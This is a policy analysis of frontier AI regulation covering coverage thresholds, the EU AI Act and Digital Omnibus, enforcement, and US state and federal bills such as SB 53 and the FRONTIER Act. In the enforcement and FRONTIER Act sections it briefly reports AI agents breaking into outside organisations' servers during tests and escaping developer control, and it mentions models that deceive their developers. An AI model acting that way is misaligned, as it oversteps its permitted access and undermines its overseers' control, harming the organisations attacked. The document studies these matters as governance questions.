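Spending is at least a better measure than revenue. A new company might raise several billion dollars from investors and train a leading model before it sells much. Under SB 53, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, and would avoid duties such as publishing a safety framework.

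A larger company might try to escape the law by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Courts and regulators have dealt with similar tricks before, and banking regulators, for example, look at whether companies are under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds up the revenue of companies under common control, treats people "acting in concert" as one person, and makes large developers disclose their main owners. These provisions should prevent the crudest evasion, though accountants could still argue about which spending on salaries and computers counts as frontier research.

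Foreign developers are harder to regulate. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three state laws apply to effectively every major frontier developer in the world, because coverage depends on where people can use a model. But a company with no staff or assets in the United States could ignore a fine, and if it publishes its weights, American hosts can run the model without its help. Its spending may also be impossible to check from abroad. Compute is somewhat easier to check, since anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters and, if the developer has published the number of training tokens, estimate the compute used to train it.

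The number of companies working at the frontier also matters. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected many more of them if bigger initial training runs stopped being the main source of progress. In May 2026, Sexton listed frontier models from only seven developers, two of them outside the United States. A rule aimed at a few large companies still seems workable, but it may not remain so because the best open-weight models are so close behind.

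### Triggers based on what a model can do

A law could avoid these proxies and apply to any model with dangerous abilities, however much it cost. Maldonado and Sexton both favour definitions based on capability. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, set the definition and update it regularly.

The main difficulty is that a developer can't measure a model's abilities until it has trained the model, so it may not learn that it needed stronger security until thieves have had months to steal the weights. Tests of ability are also much less certain than a count of operations. Two competent evaluators might disagree about whether a model gives substantial help to someone making a weapon, and the developer's legal status would depend on the answer.

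This kind of trigger also discourages developers from testing for dangerous capabilities. If a company becomes regulated when it discovers that its model can help with biological weapons, it can avoid regulation by not testing for that ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be especially harmful because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about these risks.

The EU's presumption partly reverses the incentive for developers to stay ignorant of what their models can do. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer has to show that its model is less capable than the best ones, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant. The old incentive remains below that threshold. Even above it, the developer might choose tests that make the model look weak, which is a good reason to have someone else run them.

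A law could also use a risk threshold, based on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes these from capability and compute thresholds. A risk threshold would exempt models that are capable but safe. However, nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to decide which companies a law should cover.

A law could also cover models that are new and poorly understood. American chemicals law works somewhat like this, with a list of known substances and extra requirements for anything not on it. A model would leave the frontier category once regulators understood it. This fits the purpose of frontier rules well, but someone would have to decide when a model was understood well enough.

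### Combining triggers

A law that combines two tests can cover more developers if it joins them with "or" than if it joins them with "and". SB 1047 changed from "or" to "and". The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as such models did in 2024. The second test would have brought in efficient newcomers. The final bill required both 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million, which would have excluded more models as computation became cheaper.

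| Definition | What brings a model or developer under it |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data are mainly biological sequences |
| SB 1047, May 2024 version | More than 10²⁶ operations, or enough compute to expect similar performance |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in training costs, with a separate test for fine-tuned models |
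| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties if revenue is also above $500 million |
| Michigan HB 4668 (proposed) | At least $100 million spent in a year and at least $5 million on one model |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | More than $1 billion a year spent, or planned, on frontier research |

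Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider mixed triggers. A law might cover any developer that has trained a single model above 10²⁶ operations, then regulate the whole company, including its smaller models and its security. That would have solved the o1-mini problem for any company that had also trained a model above the threshold. They see this approach as a sensible step towards a trigger based entirely on the company.

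Covering developers that meet either a compute or a spending threshold seems better than using one threshold alone, because each catches some developers that the other misses, and both are fairly predictable. Covered developers would have to test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results. The results would determine how strict their safeguards had to be, but not whether the law applied, so a company couldn't avoid the law by not testing. SB 53 already works partly this way, since it requires large developers to set their own capability thresholds, although they can choose lenient ones.

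The start-up with the $200 million budget would still fall outside the law. To cover it, a regulator would need the power to designate models based on evidence of their abilities, as the European Commission can. That would make the law less predictable for small companies, which might not learn that they were covered until after they had released a model. A legislature could make this fairer by giving designated companies a few months to comply, but if a company has already published the model's weights, the most important precautions will come too late.

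## How does the EU AI Act combine the two kinds of rule?

The European Union combines both kinds of rule in one law, the AI Act. One part regulates AI systems according to their use, and another regulates general-purpose models regardless of use. Although negotiators added the rules on models late, the EU began enforcing them in August 2026, whereas the main duties for high-risk uses don't start until December 2027.

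### How models got into the law

The European Parliament backed binding obligations on general-purpose models in June 2023. National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were less keen. In December 2022 they had agreed to postpone deciding how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose AI.

In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, they argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology. Christina Montgomery of IBM had made a similar argument to the US Senate in May. The three governments wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, with no penalties at first. The French and German governments hoped that two young companies, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany,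 could compete with American developers. Both companies had lobbied against the rules.

Parliament's negotiators refused. Supporters of binding rules argued that without such rules, a small European software firm building on someone else's model would be held responsible for faults it could neither see nor fix.

The two sides reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have fairly light duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model above its compute threshold, would have heavier ones. France, Germany and Italy got part of what they wanted, though not self-regulation, because a code of practice would supply most of the detail and open-source developers would have fewer duties. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

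### The rules on uses

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine practices that are illegal outright, including social scoring, building facial recognition databases by scraping the internet, and inferring people's emotions at work or school. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

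The ninth ban shows that a rule about a use can also reach the companies that build general tools. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ban to the Act. A company breaks it by selling a system meant for making such images, or by selling one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them without reasonable safeguards. The regulation suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, which are decisions about how to build a model.

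High-risk systems are the next tier below the bans, and a system can fall into this tier in two ways. The first is through product law. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and that kind of product needs an outside safety assessment. Software that helps to control a surgical robot would normally qualify. The Omnibus clarifies that software meant only for convenience or efficiency isn't a safety component merely because it is inside a regulated product.

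A system can also count as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. The listed uses include ranking job applicants, scoring exams, judging whether someone can repay a loan, deciding on public benefits and prioritising emergency patients. A provider is exempt from the high-risk duties if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. A provider that uses this exemption must register the system, write down its reasoning and show that reasoning to national authorities if they ask.

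The list would have covered the Dutch tax authority's model for scoring childcare benefit applications. It would not have covered Australia's Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The small lender's scoring model is a borderline case because staff fitted it to data, but Commission guidelines from 2025 exclude some simple statistical methods from that definition.

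For a tool that ranks job applicants, the high-risk rules will work roughly as follows:

1. Before selling the tool, its provider identifies the risks, checks the training data for bias and writes technical documentation. It also designs the tool to keep logs and to let a person oversee it.
2. The provider then assesses its own compliance and registers the tool in an EU database. Outside assessment is mostly for biometric systems and regulated products.
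3. The recruiter follows the instructions, puts a trained person in charge of oversight, keeps the logs for at least six months and tells applicants about the tool.
4. An applicant who suffers a significant adverse effect can ask the recruiter to explain what part the tool played in the decision.
5. The provider keeps monitoring the tool after the sale and reports serious incidents to a national authority.

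The first step is the main difference from Colorado's new act, which doesn't require anyone to check the ranking for bias. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, must also assess how a system will affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has published a draft template for these assessments and will take comments until 15 January 2027.

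The duties are much lighter for a chatbot that nobody uses for anything on the list. Its provider must tell people they are talking to AI, and companies must label deepfakes. These rules took effect on 2 August 2026, though providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output.

### The rules on models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, as 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* sets out. The provider must also give information to the companies that build on its model. That duty is the main link between the Act's rules for models and its rules for applications, because the maker of a hiring tool can't assess the tool's risks properly without knowing the limits of the underlying model. Providers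 of open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

A provider whose model poses systemic risk has to notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In its guidance on agents, the Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it designates the model as posing systemic risk.

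These duties are broad, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills them in. Independent experts led the drafting, with contributions from developers, academics and civil society, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about two months late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is for models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to do the following, among other things:

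- It assesses at least four risks, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people.
- It decides in advance what level of each risk it would accept, and what it will do if a model gets close to that level.
- It gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, a report on each model before release.
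- It reports serious incidents quickly. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. A company that doesn't sign still has the legal duties and must show some other way of meeting them. Signing doesn't prove compliance. The Omnibus text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect".

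This is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommended for risks that regulators don't yet understand well. The statute contains the principles, and experts can revise the details without a new law. The weakness is that each developer still chooses its own acceptable level of risk, so much depends on whether the AI Office questions that choice.

### Who supervises whom

The Act divides enforcement among several authorities according to who made the model, who made the system and who uses it. The table applies the rules to some typical cases.

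| Case | Supervisor | When the main duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| A chatbot from the company that made the model | AI Office | August 2026 |
| A hiring tool that another company builds on the model | National market surveillance authority | December 2027 |
| The recruiter that uses the hiring tool | National market surveillance authority | December 2027 |
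| A bank's credit-scoring system | National financial supervisor | December 2027 |
| A safety component in a surgical robot | National authority for medical devices | August 2028 |

Financial supervisors oversee AI under the Act only where it is directly connected with financial services. They therefore oversee a bank's credit scoring, but not its tool for ranking job applicants.

If the work were split when one company makes both a model and a chatbot built on it, a national authority would examine the chatbot and the AI Office would examine the model. The 2024 Act therefore gave the AI Office powers over systems built by the model's own provider. The Omnibus extends these powers to systems built by companies in the same corporate group, and to AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. But national authorities remain responsible for systems used in law enforcement,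 border control, courts and financial institutions, as well as AI in regulated products and some of the uses in Annex III, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

The AI Office's exclusive powers cover the provider and any deployer in the same group, but no other deployers. If a developer sells a system based on its own model to a business outside its group, the AI Office may supervise the developer while a national authority supervises the buyer. A national authority that suspects the developer can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will. That seems slow if the system is already making decisions about people.

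ChatGPT is also covered by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine. Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarizes work by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface on why the EU still needs both this law and the AI Act. The Digital Services Act deals with risks from ChatGPT's design and use, such as effects on elections and children, but it doesn't regulate how OpenAI trains a model. Böswald wants the two enforcement teams to connect their risk assessments, which is sensible given that both teams are in the Commission.

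### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and a year later for products. They need technical standards to work well. The Act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies. Without one, the company has to guess what a regulator will accept. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

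Many national governments were late too. They were supposed to name a single point of contact for enforcement by August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who theirs was, according to Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet that cited a European Parliament briefing.

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Accounts differ on when the EU adopted it because there were several steps. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026)). The Council gave final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)), six days before the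 high-risk rules would have started.

The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. If a provider puts even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A company with a biased hiring tool therefore has a reason to launch it in November 2027 and avoid significant changes afterwards. For systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends in 2030.

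The Omnibus also moves some of the rules on AI uses towards sector law. Machinery makers will follow AI requirements in the EU's machinery regulation instead of those in the Act. For other products, the Commission can limit the Act's duties where product law already protects people equally well, and it must decide by August 2027 where to do so.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that these changes are "more cosmetic than real". In Raposo's view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the EU has only given itself more time. This seems right for the maker of a hiring tool, whose duties will be much the same when they take effect. The criticism is less fair for machinery makers, who get a single set of rules.

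The Commission's own figures suggest that the average burden is modest. In its 2021 proposal, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of about 5% to 9% of the system's value. Organisations using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. But costs could be much higher for a company without a quality management system, which the study behind the estimate said would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from nothing. A medical device maker already has such a system, while a start-up selling its first hiring tool probably doesn't. To reduce this burden, the Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified version, which the 2024 Act had offered only to the very smallest. The estimates also predate the rules on models,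 so they don't include the cost of complying with those rules.

The bans took effect first, and the model rules took effect before the high-risk rules even though negotiators added the model rules more than two years later. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay to the high-risk rules doesn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over models. One reason the model rules moved faster is that they need one regulator and a code for a few dozen companies, whereas the high-risk rules need standards for many kinds of system and working authorities in 27 countries. Politics probably mattered too, because the high-risk duties would fall on many European manufacturers, banks and employers at a time when the EU was worried about competitiveness, while the strictest model duties fall mostly on foreign companies.

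This is good evidence that a legislature can start regulating models sooner than uses, but not evidence about which kind of rule prevents more harm. The Act's high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so it does not yet cover many of the everyday harms that frontier laws miss. Until then, an applicant in Paris whom a biased tool rejects can rely only on older laws, such as those on discrimination and on fully automated decisions.

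### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August, the AI Office could ask developers for information but could not make them cooperate. While Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions examine its Claude Mythos model, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would, if necessary, make sure it got access once its powers began (IAPP).

The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes, have a model withdrawn and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for using these powers. Evaluators can be given access to a model's weights and source code, and to anything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging so that the developer doesn't learn what the evaluators tested. In urgent cases, the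 Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be an infringement.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It says it prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for when these don't work. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The questions were mostly about safety and copyright, and the Commission didn't name the companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

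The first real test concerns OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and a similar case at Anthropic, which disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Commission officials said both companies had told them before the incidents became public (Euronext). That is hard to reconcile with a complaint from Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, that the EU had learned of OpenAI's attack from a company blog post (Yicai).

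In October the Commission asked both companies for information about the incidents, and it later asked for more. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of early December, it had announced no formal proceedings or fines against either company under the Act.

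The companies may have a strong defence. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code gives this view some support, because it calls for developers to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Code can't override an exemption in the Act. If the exemption covers an attack on an outside company, the rules on loss of control will be much weaker than they look, and the EU would have to amend the Act. A rule on the developer's conduct, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would avoid the problem.

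Many critics think the EU is being too timid. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November, The Future Society and two other campaign groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, called on EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

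The Commission can now demand a model's weights, but a few dozen specialists can't examine the models of more than 30 companies in any depth, so they will have to pick a handful to examine and largely trust what companies say about the rest. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

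## How have US states and Congress divided the task?

The European Union put rules for frontier models and rules for AI applications in one act. American states have also passed both kinds, usually as separate statutes, but Congress has passed neither a frontier law nor a broad law on applications. Since June 2026, members of Congress have published several proposals, mostly about frontier models. Much of the argument over them has been about what would happen to existing state laws.

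### Three states with similar frontier laws

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the new law took effect on 1 January 2026. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes the signing as the end of a "years-long lobbying battle" and says the law immediately became a top target in Washington. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments in March 2026 brought its wording close to California's, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315).

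All three use the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for coverage and $500 million in revenue for the extra duties. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, says all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

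The laws are about catastrophic risk, which has a precise legal meaning. In California it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
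- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- escape the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" exclude most everyday harm. Chatbots may have handled millions of conversations about suicide badly in 2025, but each conversation is a separate incident. A hiring tool could unfairly reject 50,000 people without causing any injury or property damage the definition counts.

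California's main duties work as follows:

1. A large developer publishes a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* notes that the framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, and that the developer must review it every year.
2. Before releasing a new or modified frontier model, the developer publishes a report on its abilities, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add the results of their risk assessments.
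3. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models.
4. A developer reports a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

The act also protects employees who report serious dangers. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

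California sets no minimum level of safety and doesn't require an outside audit of whether a developer follows its own framework. A developer breaks the law if it ignores its framework, but it can write a lenient one. AEI defends this approach as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument for 2025, when the legislature knew little about what developers were doing, but it is weaker if the state still learns very little once the law is in force.

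The definition of a critical safety incident is a large part of the problem. In California, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, which helps explain why a state official thought the attack fell below the threshold. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

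The same states regulate uses of AI through other laws. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in employment decisions, and they may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. California has a law on companion chatbots and rules on automated decisions. A rejected applicant in Chicago would therefore rely on Illinois's civil rights law rather than SB 315.

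### What preemption could remove

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws in areas it has the power to regulate. It can also set a minimum standard and let states go further. HIPAA, for example, generally leaves stricter state health privacy laws in place.

Preemption forces supporters of frontier rules and supporters of use-based rules to argue about the same bill. Suppose Congress passes a law that covers only frontier models. Illinois could still regulate hiring tools if the law overrode only state frontier laws. But if it overrode all state AI laws, job applicants would lose Illinois's protections without gaining federal ones. Someone worried mainly about biological weapons might accept that, but someone worried mainly about discrimination would have no reason to.

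Congress has rejected broad preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed that December.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so this one tried to pressure states instead. It created a Department of Justice task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Department of Commerce to identify the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. It also directed officials to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws.

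Under the order, the draft law should preserve state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Officials could add other topics to the list, which did not include hiring, lending or medical decisions. The list applied only to the draft law, so it didn't stop the task force from challenging a child safety law.

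The White House published its framework for legislation in March 2026. *Patchwork or Consensus*, a report from the Institute for Family Studies (Hayden, 2026), notes that the administration defended the framework by criticising both Colorado's first AI law, which was about uses, and New York's RAISE Act, which was about frontier developers. The administration's aim therefore went beyond moving frontier rules to the federal level.

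*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, LawAI, 2026) reports that the administration's position on frontier models softened after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. In early June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

### The June draft

Two days after the text of that order was reported, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It covered workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's frontier rules as the most important part for many AI companies.

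The draft used the same $500 million revenue threshold as the states and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on use and deployment.

Even this distinction covered more than frontier safety. A document from Trahan's office, quoted by Roll Call, said the draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarks. Neither law is mainly about catastrophes. The document said the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws, with state attorneys general still able to enforce the standards, but the bill itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

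Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". Bullock thought that the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but that its preemption of state laws made it "net-negative as written". This seems right, because the draft's new federal duties were mostly about catastrophes, but it would also have removed some state rules that had other purposes.

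### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan replaced the frontier part of the draft with a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Trahan's office said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the sponsors had narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of feedback.

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. The lowest covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The middle tier covers those that, over the previous 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For the top tier, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. This resembles the mixed trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan considered, because training compute determines whether the law covers a developer, and the company's size determines most of its duties.

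| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Frontier developers in the middle and top tiers |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |
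| Who can sue | State attorney general | State attorney general | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages after enactment |

The federal bill would require a company that had spent $2 billion but earned $60 million to publish a framework, while neither state law would. If the company had earned $40 million, none of the three would require one, however powerful its models were.

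A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, whereas California lets developers decide most of the content. Developers in the middle and top tiers would also need a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their frameworks.

Those in the top tier would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safety measures are good enough. The bill defines good enough as reducing the risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Assessors could easily disagree about those probabilities. The organisation could lose its licence for approving a model that turned out to be too dangerous, which gives it a reason to be careful, but victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for willful misconduct.

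This last duty starts a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first organisation with room for a client. If no suitable organisation applies, the duty never starts. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no private market for this work exists yet and that the government should do it at first. The bill doesn't provide for the government to step in, although the yearly audits would begin even if this duty never did.

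The bill would deal with an attack like the one on Hugging Face better than California's law does. Under the bill, "loss of control" of a frontier model is a critical safety incident whether or not anyone gets hurt, and the developer must report it within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it has happened. The bill's list of definitions omits the term, though, so a developer might argue that agents misbehaving in a test were still under its control.

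The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, renewable if the danger continued. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violations could lead to prison. The bill would also limit federal power by making this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of such a risk.

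The bill's coverage has two weaknesses. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but may not lower them, so only Congress could extend the bill to dangerous models trained efficiently enough to stay below 10²⁶ operations. The bill also has no route for whistleblowers to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Any member of the public, including employees, could report an incident confidentially, but employees might need to report other things too.

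### What the FRONTIER Act would do to state laws

Section 9 of the bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and reporting of related incidents. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names the laws of California, New York and Illinois. If so, "new" is an odd choice of word, since SB 53 is already in force. A court would probably need to decide whether the clause covers existing duties, unless Congress deletes the word.

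Under Section 9, states may still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors, and control how their own agencies use AI. The table's column for the December 2025 order shows what the order told officials to preserve in their draft law.

| State law | December 2025 order | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not on the list | Overridden for three years | Mostly overridden, with no end date |
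| California's AB 2013, on training data | Not on the list | Overridden for three years | Probably survives |
| Colorado's act on consequential decisions | Not on the list | Deployers' duties survive; developers' duties unclear | Survives |
| Laws protecting children from chatbots | Preserved | Survive if they regulate use | Survive |
| General consumer protection law | Not an AI law | Probably survives | Survives |

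Colorado requires developers of hiring tools to document them for employers, and the June draft could have caused a dispute about whether that requirement regulates development. The requirement should survive the FRONTIER Act because it does not concern catastrophic risk. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI should also survive because it relies on general state laws. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers probably would too, since Section 9 covers disclosures by developers and not by their employees.

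The bill would therefore leave state laws on uses of AI alone, which answers the main objection to federal frontier laws. But it would remove some frontier rules without replacing them. For example, the federal law wouldn't require a framework from a company with $40 million in revenue that had trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, and states couldn't require one either. States might have more freedom to regulate smaller models, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models only. But this isn't certain, because the wording on preemption refers to any "AI model".

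The bill would also leave a gap in time, because Section 9 would apply as soon as the president signed it. Federal frameworks and audits wouldn't be due for up to a year, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the system for receiving incident reports. Developers would have to publish reports on new models immediately, but for several months there might be nobody with a legal right to be told about an attack like the one in July 2026. The sponsors could fix this by adding a sentence that keeps each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it begins.

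Read literally, Section 9 would also leave states free to regulate safety itself. A state could perhaps require developers to isolate the agents they test, because such a rule isn't about disclosure, audits or incident reports. It couldn't require a licence, because the clause on audits covers any requirement for certification or approval. The sponsors may not have intended to treat the two rules differently.

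### Proposals since September

Most of the later proposals are less developed than the FRONTIER Act. On 10 September, Semafor reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

On 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups urged the Senate's leaders to include in such a bill standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to add their own rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The letter's opposition to preemption drew support from across the political spectrum, including from the progressive consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

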